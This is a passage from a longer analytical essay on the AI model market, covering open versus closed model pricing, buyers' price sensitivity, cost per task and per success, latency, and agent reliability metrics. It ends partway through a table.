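Much of the public evidence about which models people pay for comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, so the models' shares of usage on OpenRouter don't describe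 the whole economy.

These customers can choose between closed models, which only the developer and its partners run, and open models, whose parameters the developer publishes. Any company with suitable computers can host an open model, so several hosts often compete to sell the same one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of 152 open and closed models, controlling for their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. In one version of the analysis, being open lowered the logarithm of the price by 2, so an open model costs about 13% (*e*⁻²) as much as a closed one with the same score. The 2026 version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, also puts open models' prices about 90% lower.

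Open models have a minority of the market on OpenRouter, whereas they should have most of it if buyers had enough capability and were now choosing by price. Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, although the paper's introduction says it stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue give an average of 20%. These estimates differ even for some of the same months, but all are below half. Open models' share of spending is even smaller. Nagle and Yue found that closed models process 80% of tokens at six times the price, which would give them 96% of spending.

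Nagle and Yue also looked for dominated purchases, in which a buyer used a closed model although an open one had a higher benchmark score and a lower price. They calculated that moving all these purchases to those open models would cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimated that this would save buyers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, with other methods giving between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. They compared only benchmark scores and prices, and they treat the sum as an estimate of how much buyers value everything else. A summary by MIT Sloan calls the 70% savings "left on the table", which is accurate only if the models are otherwise equal.

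### Unmeasured quality, trust and switching costs

That "everything else" may include advantages of closed models that the benchmarks miss, such as failing less often. Buyers may also trust the sellers of closed models more, want their customer support, or find it troublesome to switch. If the reason is quality or support, the benchmarks omit something buyers value, but if it is the trouble of switching, buyers could be slow to act even on complete benchmarks.

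Some purchases suggest that a model has qualities benchmarks don't measure. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) notes that programmers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, that programmers may have liked the brand, or that their coding tools may have worked better with it. Google had also just released Gemini 2.5 Pro, at first only in a version that limited how much each developer could use.

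Demirer and colleagues found large differences in price between hosts of the same open model. Differences in ability that benchmarks miss can't easily explain this, because the model is nearly identical wherever it runs, although hosts can limit how much text it accepts or run it with less numerical precision. Hosts that generated text faster charged more, which shows that speed can have market value when the benchmark score is the same. In about 14% of the study's daily observations, a host took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. Buyers may also care about how a host handles their data. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle compares these hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux and takes on the risk of failures and security problems.

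The evidence on how readily customers switch models is mixed. OpenRouter makes the technical part of switching easy, and its customers do switch. None of its ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February. But companies on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, Demirer and colleagues' other data source, switched less. In a typical month, more than half of them used a single model, and most of the rest used one model for over 90% of their work.

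A model can win customers by being better, then keep them after rivals catch up because switching is difficult. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, tracked groups of customers who started using a model in the same month. About 40% of the early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. The researchers suggest that the early users had a task no previous model could do, and built their software around the first one that could.

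Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that buyers treat open and closed models almost as separate markets. He grouped each company's models into tiers, such as flagship and value, and estimated where customers go when one product's price changes. When a product's price rises by 10%, another product of the same type, open or closed, gains about 1.3% on average, while one of the other type gains about 0.08%. The ratio is about 15 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49. Lisk's model divides products only into open and closed, so another division, such as expensive and cheap, might matter as much.

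Customers on OpenRouter replaced their favourite models within months, so general reluctance to change is a poor explanation for what holds open models back there. The cause probably has to do with how buyers see open models in particular. These studies can't show whether it is mainly worse unmeasured performance, weaker support or distrust, because none of them changes one while holding the others fixed. A useful test would be for a trusted cloud company to start hosting an existing open model at the going price. If use of the model rose sharply, trust and support would be the better explanation.

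### How strongly buyers respond to price

Two studies of OpenRouter appear to contradict each other on how much price affects use. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning a 10% price cut leads to about 12% more use. Aubakirova and colleagues report that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use and describe demand as relatively insensitive to price.

The two studies make different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted every model's price against its use and fitted a line to the points. A more expensive model is usually also better, so its quality attracts customers even as its price deters them. Suppose a strong model costs $2 per million tokens, a weak one costs $0.20, and both process the same number of tokens. The line between them is flat, as if price had no effect on use. But if only the strong model became 10% cheaper, its use might still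 rise by 12%.

Demirer and colleagues hold quality fixed by comparing hosts of the same open model. Their main estimate measures how much a host's use rises when its price falls relative to other hosts of that model on the same day, after allowing for each host's usual level of use. Holding quality fixed nearly doubled the estimated price elasticity, from −0.55 when they compared different models to −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts gave −1.11.

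Moving to another host of the same model is also the easiest switch a customer can make, so −1.11 probably overstates how much total AI use would rise if every price fell. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter itself, which can choose the host automatically and takes price into account. The estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with values on either side of −1. Demirer and colleagues call the estimate preliminary, and the abstract of the 2026 version omits it. Lisk's estimate for whole product tiers was −0.78, but it became −1.10 when he assumed a smaller total market.

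These estimates support one part of Christensen's account. When the leading measure is equal, as it is between hosts of the same model, buyers respond strongly to price and less strongly to latency. In the main estimate, a 10% longer wait before the first output was associated with about 1.2% less use. The true effect could be larger, because heavy use slows popular hosts, which masks some of the effect of latency on demand.

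### Different models for different jobs

So far, we have assumed that buyers agree on which model is better and disagree only about how much the difference is worth. Economists call this vertical differentiation. Products are horizontally differentiated when, at the same price, some buyers prefer one and some prefer another. A single benchmark score can represent only vertical differentiation.

Fradkin looked for horizontal differentiation, in which customers differ over which product they prefer, by tracking how usage changed when companies released new models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell sharply, but use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model showed no obvious change. If everyone had wanted the best model for the money, the new one should have taken customers from its rivals too. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code also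 divided their work among several models. Fradkin concludes that a company without the highest-scoring model can still attract many customers at a good price.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Within weeks, customers were using it more than any comparable model Fradkin tracked, and none of those models lost use at the time. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in August 2025 with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model. It quickly gained a large market share, while Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its previous trend.

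These releases resemble the early stage of new-market disruption, because people seem to have used the cheap models for new purposes instead of moving existing work to them. Christensen's later stage, in which the newcomer improves and takes the established product's customers, doesn't appear in these data. The evidence has other weaknesses. OpenRouter was growing quickly throughout the period, so a model could lose customers to a rival and still process more tokens. Grok Code Fast 1 was also free on Roo Code, so its early success may be due more to free access than to speed. In a similar analysis of Azure, the share of companies using the two most popular models fell steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

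Needs also vary by type of work. Demirer and colleagues found that the models people used in late 2025 had an average Intelligence Index of 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation but $0.17 for translation. Translators may therefore already have more capability than they need, while programmers still need more.

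### Whether AI buyers have enough capability

The best evidence for oversupply is that most buyers don't use the most capable models available. In December 2025, at least 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models with an index of about 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many purposes the last gains in capability aren't worth the higher price.

But buyers also moved to more capable models during 2025, when the median index, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the journal version of the paper, which concludes that firms use falling prices to buy more capable models and not only to save money. The rising index alone is weak evidence for this, because new models often cost the same as the ones they replace, and even a buyer who had all the capability they needed would accept an upgrade at no extra cost. The stronger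 evidence is that the average price per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. Buyers could have kept the same capability and paid much less, so their needs seem to have risen as the models improved.

Continued demand for expensive models is also evidence that oversupply is not the whole explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used about 1.5 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, although it cost 13 times as much ($1.96 per million tokens against $0.15). The most expensive models had little use. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens and processed less than a thousandth as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though OpenAI had only recently released it.

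Expensive models can sell well for two reasons, and only the first contradicts Christensen. If people pay more because the model solves harder tasks, they don't yet have enough capability. If they pay more because it fails less often or because their employer trusts the company, the market may already have moved on to reliability, which comes before price in the order he described. Market shares look the same in both cases. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the demand for Claude to both quality and reliability, but their data measure neither.

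Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show a large move to cheaper models. Buyers have more choice: the OECD counted 22 active text models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026, with better ones becoming available at lower prices. Yet in Lisk's data, which run to February 2026, open models had 25% of tokens, and Google, xAI and Anthropic were the three largest suppliers. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026) claims that companies treated heavy use of the most powerful models as a sign of progress in the first half of the year, but now match models to jobs by cost, latency and capability. DualEntry is a software vendor, however, and gives no figures for how many companies have changed their habits. In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which suggests that Stripe expects customers to use many models.

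The oversupply reading would be wrong for a given kind of work if buyers kept paying more for higher scores alone. The clearest case would involve two equally fast and reliable models from the same company, with the more capable one priced well above the other. Programmers would still be short of capability if they kept choosing the more expensive model as both improved. A Premium that stayed the same or grew with each extra point would also count against oversupply. Posted prices currently offer some evidence of this. Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on a 100-point index goes with a price about 4% higher, so an extra point adds the most to the price at the top of the scale. But sellers set those prices, and most tokens come from models lower in the range. Buyers would provide evidence for oversupply if they switched to a cheaper model once it reached the level they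 had been using, and didn't move back up after the next release.

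## Measuring cost and time

Providers charge by the token, but a model's price per token is a poor guide to what a finished task will cost. A model with a low price per token can use so many tokens, or fail so often, that its finished tasks cost more. Similarly, a model that generates tokens quickly may still take a long time to finish a task because it generates so many of them.

### From tokens to finished work

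The cost of one attempt is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the agent reads and writes. PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, describes an example task in which an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At those prices, the attempt would cost $0.60 for reading and $0.60 for writing, or $1.20 in all.

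For a long task, the result of this calculation can be much too high. An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step, and providers discount text they have recently stored, or cached. With Astra, storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, and rereading it costs 90% less than ordinary input. If an agent sends the same 50,000 tokens 20 times, the cost without caching is $10. With caching, the first send costs about $0.63 and the other 19 cost $0.95 together, for a total of about $1.58.

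Cost per task is the total spending on a test divided by the number of tasks attempted. Cost per success is the same spending divided by the number of tasks solved. If an agent makes one attempt at each task, at a cost of *c* dollars and with a probability *p* of success, its cost per success is *c*/*p*. Neither measure includes what happens after a failure. If somebody has to repair each failure at a cost of *F* dollars, the average cost of getting a task done is

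*c* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Agents A and B from the earlier example still solve 80% and 70% of their tasks. A still costs $4 an attempt, but B's price has fallen from $1 to $0.40.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost per success | $5.00 | $0.57 |
| Cost with repair, if *F* is $10 | $6.00 | $3.40 |
| Cost with repair, if *F* is $100 | $24.00 | $30.40 |

Over ten attempts, A costs $36 more than B and saves one repair on average. A is therefore cheaper overall if a repair costs more than $36, which is what someone paid $60 an hour earns in 36 minutes. A's cost per success is almost nine times B's, so that measure alone would favour B however expensive the failures were.

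PitchBook interprets cost per success as the cost of trying until the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so B needs about 1.43 attempts at $0.40 each, which again comes to $0.57. This holds only if attempts are independent. If B always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others, retrying the others only adds cost. PitchBook warns that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the formula makes cheap models look better than they are. Retrying also requires recognising failures, and if a person has to check each answer, the checking may cost more than the attempt.

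Cost per success differs most from cost per task when agents usually fail. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. The first three columns below come from *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. The last column is calculated from them.

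| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

By the repair formula, Opus 5.5 is a better choice than Carbon only if a failure costs more than about $3,200 to repair. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a lead of 1.1 percentage points. With a lead of two points, it would be about $1,800. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra comes first outside the three fields where the filters intervened. A buyer who works in other fields would therefore face a different cost per success.

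### A cost-controlled comparison of coding agents

Agent developers claimed record scores on coding tests well before they commonly published what those scores cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three prominent agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three had elaborate scaffolds to handle code that failed its tests. LDB debugged the code, Reflexion had the model write down what had gone wrong before trying again, and LATS explored alternative solutions.

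The researchers compared these agents with much simpler methods. In one, which they called warming, a model tried each problem up to five times, with a little more randomness in the later attempts, and stopped when its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. In another, called escalation, a cheap model tried first and more expensive models took over if it failed. These are the average results of five runs:

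| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB was as accurate as warming but cost 2.6 times as much. None of the papers that introduced the three agents reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper comparing a new agent with warming or escalation on this test.

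The table also shows how cost per success can mislead. GPT-3.5 has by far the lowest, at about 0.04 cents per solved problem, compared with 1.6 cents for warming. But warming is cheaper overall if repairing a failure costs more than about 8 cents, and paying a programmer to do it would cost more than that.

Cost matters even to researchers who aren't trying to save money, because without a spending limit, a developer can get a higher rank by paying for more attempts. Developers had credited their agents' success to planning, reflection and debugging, but simply trying again worked as well, so the higher scores were not evidence that those techniques helped. Scores can keep rising over a huge number of attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, solved close to 0% of its problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

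However, HumanEval is unusually favourable to retrying, because its problems are short and include example tests that an agent can use to decide when to stop. An agent drafting a contract has no similar tests to check its work against. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection and debugging may prove useful on harder programming tasks.

Some costs occur only once, before the agent starts work. In a second experiment, the researchers searched for agent designs that would use fewer tokens on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles. With GPT-3.5, the design they found cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The search cost about $2.71, so the new design saved money overall only for users with more than about 1,350 questions.

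The format of a test can also distort the measured cost. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about long novels, presents all the questions about a novel at once, so a model that processes the whole book does so only once. In this format, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as processing the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and then the retrieval system costs less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy.

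### Whether a benchmark should use dollars

Kapoor and colleagues themselves make a good argument for leaving money out of the primary score. They distinguish model evaluation, in which researchers want to know which changes improve a model, from downstream evaluation, in which a developer wants to know which model to buy. Prices are a poor measure for model evaluation because a result from 2024 should still mean the same thing in 2026, but its cost in dollars will have changed. A large company may also charge less because of its size and not because its method is better. Researchers can instead compare models trained with the same amount of computing.

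Price changes are useful information for a buyer, and substitutes for price can be badly wrong. When the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x22B model, it published a chart comparing models by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. By that measure, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for the Mixtral model. Each developer could also choose whichever substitute made its own model look efficient.

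Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of input and output tokens alongside the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. An evaluator who does this can keep success rate as the fixed primary measure and still give buyers the cost information they need. For agents, the record should also list cached tokens separately, because their price is very different.

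### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In October 2025, the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) extended cost measurement to web browsing, scientific research and customer service as well as coding. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of HAL's nine benchmarks. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, GPT-5 and a low-effort version of o4-mini in four each, and DeepSeek R1 in none.

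HAL's frontier is a convex hull, which is harder to get onto than the frontier defined earlier, because users can mix agents. In the HumanEval table, no system dominates a single attempt by GPT-4, since escalation is cheaper but less accurate and warming is more accurate but more expensive. But suppose a user sends a random 76% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation. The mixture costs $1.93, the same as GPT-4, but solves about 91.2% of the problems compared with GPT-4's 89.6%, so GPT-4 is off the hull. Mixing is less practical for a company that has to test and approve every agent it uses, since it would have to maintain two.

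Under the repair formula, a user should switch from one agent on the hull to the next more expensive one when *F* reaches the extra cost divided by the extra success rate. For A and B, that is $3.60/0.1, or $36. An agent off the hull isn't the cheapest choice at any value of *F*.

HAL draws its frontier as a hull starting from zero accuracy at zero cost, because users can decide not to use an agent. The frontier therefore always includes the agent with the lowest cost per success, however few tasks that agent solves. Gemini 2.0 Flash appears on the frontier seven times, but its price per token was so low that these places are weaker evidence of its ability to solve tasks than they seem.

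The frontier changes if one replaces dollars with tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it took but on the dollar frontier in only one. It could use tokens efficiently and still be expensive, because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. A later Claude model had the same problem. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what three models used to complete Artificial Analysis's set of tests:

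| Model | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 81 million | $859 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 92 million | $1,201 |

Claude used the fewest tokens but cost the most. A frontier based on tokens stays valid longer than one based on cost, because it doesn't change when a company changes its prices. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent, though, because larger models generally need more computation per token.

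HAL's best-known cost comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Testing GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while testing Claude Sonnet 4 in another, Browser-Use, cost $1,577, about nine times as much. Accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two runs used different models and scaffolds, so the cost gap can't be attributed to either one. On three other benchmarks, the researchers ran the same models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually solved fewer tasks.

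Higher reasoning settings didn't reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Chance alone would produce a similar result if the setting had no effect, so this is evidence against a dependable benefit, not evidence that more reasoning does harm. The researchers could afford only one run for most combinations, and small benchmarks produce many ties. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

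Results from 2026 are more favourable to reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that every effort setting of GPT-6 Astra was on its frontier of score and cost, from $0.82 per task at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest, so each step up in cost brought a higher score. The models are newer, and an index of ten evaluations can detect gains too small to see in one run of a 50-task test. Evaluators of such a model need to state which setting produced a score, because the cost per task varies fourfold between settings.

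### Why token prices and task costs move apart

Published comparisons now regularly include cost per task. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began to include cached input tokens in its costs, and at that time it put Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task and Claude Fable 5 at $3.25 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm adds up the cost of each type of token in an evaluation, divides by the number of tasks, and averages the evaluations using the same weights as in its Intelligence Index. Dividing this figure by a model's index value does not give a cost per success, because some parts of the index are ratings from comparing two models' work rather than pass rates.

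ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, also reports costs per task. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives two results on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better on both accuracy and cost, solving 77.1% at $0.96 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort solved 69.2% at $3.47.

When a new model comes out, the cost of a task can change by a very different amount from the price of a token. If every token had the same price, the cost of a task would be that price multiplied by the number of tokens used. GPT-5.5 had twice the token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but used about 40% fewer tokens. Multiplying 2 by 0.6 gives 1.2, which matches the rise of about 20% in the cost of running the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

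GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost only about 60% more per task. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol. At 2.5 times the price per token, it should have cost about 17% less than Sol, but it cost about 15% more, probably because many of the tokens it saved were cached ones, which were already cheap.

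Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26, largely because Fable wrote 78,000 tokens per task and Astra wrote 27,000.

By November, models with similar scores differed even more in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 55 on version 5 of the index. Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it cost about six times as much per task as Sol. A buyer would need to value those four points highly to justify the difference. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed Carbon with a score of 65.

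The price of OpenAI's leading models has not fallen steadily. In April 2024, a million input tokens cost $30 with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $10 with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. By September 2026, they cost $4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 with Astra. Evaluators have also moved to much longer tasks. A single attempt at a HumanEval problem cost about 1.2 cents with GPT-4 in 2024. An average index task with Astra at its highest setting cost almost 280 times as much, even though Astra's input price was the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

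The cost of a given level of AI capability can therefore fall quickly while the bill rises for a company that always buys the newest model and gives it harder work. GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched the index score of Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, and testing it cost about $1,200, a quarter of what it cost to test Opus. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now tracks the cost per task of models that reach given levels of capability.

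### Three measures of waiting

A user may care about first-token delay (how soon an answer starts), output speed (how fast it appears, in tokens per second), or time to completion (how long until the work is finished). Many leaderboards use "latency" to mean only first-token delay.

Different models lead on different measures of speed. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the shortest delay, at 0.35 seconds, and Mercury 2 with the highest output speed, at 939 tokens per second. Neither was among the four most capable models. A later edition highlighted time per task, with GPT-6 Luna at low effort the fastest, at 0.6 minutes.

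A single model call takes roughly the first-token delay plus the number of output tokens divided by the output speed. An agent makes many calls, so its total time is the sum of those calls plus the time its tools take. At 52 tokens per second, Astra takes almost nine minutes to write the 27,000 tokens it uses on an average index task. A one-second difference in first-token delay would hardly matter in a single long answer, but it could matter more than anything else in a voice conversation, where each reply is short.

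Output speed can also be misleading, because a model that writes faster may need more tokens for the same task. In a release comparison from Artificial Analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 79 tokens per second and Astra wrote 52, so Sonnet would finish later if it needed more than about one and a half times as many tokens. The number of turns also affects completion time. On GDPval, a test of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If each turn began with a two-second delay, the delays would add up to two minutes per task for Fable and 48 seconds for Astra.

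A single average can mislead when a few tasks are very slow. If 90 tasks take 40 seconds each and ten take two hours each, the median is 40 seconds, but the mean is more than 12 minutes. When *AI Agents That Matter* tested LATS with an older version of GPT-3.5, some problems took over two hours, and one was still running after five. The paper counted that problem as a failure but left its time and cost out of the totals, so the published figures understate both.

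A test that reports success, cost and time together can reveal tradeoffs that any two of them would hide. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, tested how well agents use information from earlier conversations. Every entry has to report all three. These are some of the results for the same model and scaffold with different memory systems, over 600 tasks:

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Total cost | Median time per task |
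|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 70.7% | $96.21 | 37.7 seconds |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | $84.65 | 55.3 seconds |
| Honcho | 68.5% | $142.85 | 44.7 seconds |
| Built-in memory | 65.7% | $61.48 | 44.4 seconds |

Hindsight is cheaper and more accurate than Honcho, but Honcho is faster. Mem0 is cheaper, more accurate and faster than Honcho. Rathi and colleagues work for the company that makes Mem0, so an independent test would be more persuasive, although they published the full record of every run. They also kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Luna could complete it when given the relevant history, which gives Luna an advantage over the other models they tested. That doesn't affect the table, because every row uses Luna.

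Claude Sonnet 5 with the built-in memory of its scaffold, Claude Code, was the fastest entry, with a median time of 32.2 seconds, but it completed only 26.3% of the tasks. The median includes failures as well as successes, so an agent that fails quickly will look fast. Evaluators can avoid this by also reporting how long the successful attempts took.

### Paying for speed

Providers can make the same model faster or cheaper by changing how they run it. Rathi and colleagues point out that the choice of batch size and hardware involves a tradeoff between cost and latency. Batching processes several users' requests together. A processor has to load the model's parameters from memory to write each token, but it can use one load for a whole batch. It then produces more tokens per second in total, but each user gets fewer.

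For example, suppose a machine costs one cent a second to run. With one user, it writes 100 tokens per second, at a cost of $100 per million tokens. With 50 users, it writes 40 tokens per second for each of them, or 2,000 in total, and the cost falls to $5 per million. Each user waits two and a half times as long, but each token costs a twentieth as much. Faster chips, or more chips per model, can shorten the wait, but they cost money.

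A user can also pay more to get an answer sooner by running several attempts at once. Suppose B takes ten minutes per attempt, its attempts are independent, and a test can check whether an answer is correct. The user could allow up to three attempts, either one after another or all at the same time.

| | One after another | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Average cost | $0.56 | $1.20 |
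| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Longest time | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Running the three attempts together costs more than twice as much as running them one at a time, because the user pays for all three even when the first would have been enough. It saves about four minutes on average and 20 in the worst case. If B's failures are correlated, the extra attempts add less to the chance of success in both columns.

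Providers can sell these choices as separate services, with a higher price for priority or a lower one for bulk work that can wait. Kapoor and colleagues mention bulk charges as one reason why a model has no single cost. To decide whether a faster service is worth buying, a user can add the cost of waiting to the repair formula:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*F* + *wT*

Here, *T* is the time to completion in hours and *w* is the cost of an hour of waiting. If a faster service raises the price of an attempt from $4 to $8 and saves five minutes, it is worthwhile when *w* is more than $48. A programmer who waits for the answer may well cost that much. For a job that runs overnight, *w* is close to zero, so the slower, cheaper service is better.

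Extra speed doesn't always cost more, because the faster option may be a different, cheaper model. Tamindir reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra finishes tasks more than three times as fast as GPT-6.1 Sol at half the token price. A buyer would still need to check whether Terra succeeds as often on the relevant tasks.

### When cost and time are too unstable to rank

HAL recorded how long its agents took but did not publish the times. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines in parallel to finish in hours rather than weeks, so an agent could be delayed by a machine that started slowly, a busy server, or a provider's limit on requests. Those delays came from the evaluation and might not affect an ordinary user. The researchers planned to measure latency later by running a small sample of tasks one at a time. A ranking by time may mostly reflect the test setup unless the evaluator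 has done this or has measured agents under the load that real users create.

Cost also varies between runs, because an agent doesn't take the same steps every time. In the HumanEval comparison, an agent that combined LDB with Reflexion cost between $6.19 and $9.63 over five runs. Warming cost $2.45 on average, and a version that retried without adding randomness cost $2.51. Their ranges overlapped, so ranking one above the other on cost would be unreasonable. LATS never cost less than $123, and variation between runs is unlikely to bring it close to the others.

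Accounting errors can be larger than the differences between agents. HAL counted cached tokens at full price for one of its coding scaffolds, which overstates that scaffold's cost. Providers can also change what they serve under the same model name. One replaced its DeepSeek R1 with a newer version, and OpenRouter could by default send successive calls to hosts that ran the same model at different numerical precision. An evaluator who repeats a test a month later may therefore be measuring a different system.

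Costs per task are comparable only if they come from the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists Claude Opus 5 at low effort at $0.43 per task, using version 4.1.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists the same setting at $1.10, using version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.1 went from $7.63 to $12.99 when the index moved to version 5. The newer versions contain different evaluations, including long agent tasks, which probably explains most of the increase. A reader who missed the version change could conclude that Anthropic had raised its prices.

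A price cut can immediately reverse a ranking by cost. Anthropic would have had to cut Fable 5.1's prices by 57% to match Astra's cost per task in September. OpenAI had made a larger cut, of 80%, to the price of its o3 model. A ranking by cost should therefore include its date and the token counts used to calculate it, and it should treat two systems as tied when their difference is within the variation between runs.

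An unstable measurement can still help a buyer who has a time limit in mind. If one agent takes between 30 and 50 seconds, depending on the time of day, and another takes 40, they can't be ranked reliably by speed. But the buyer can still tell that both would meet a two-minute limit and miss a five-second one.

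## Measuring reliability and autonomy

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and its cost and running time can also vary between runs. An average success rate does not show this variation or how much help the agent would need from a person in ordinary use.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents have equal averages, as in the earlier example. One succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and the other always solves the same nine tasks out of ten but never the tenth. If a user picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the first agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding every time. The second has a 90% chance, because it fails only if the user picks the tenth task.

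Two measures separate these agents: pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, outcome consistency, which measures how often repeated runs of a task end the same way.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
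|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
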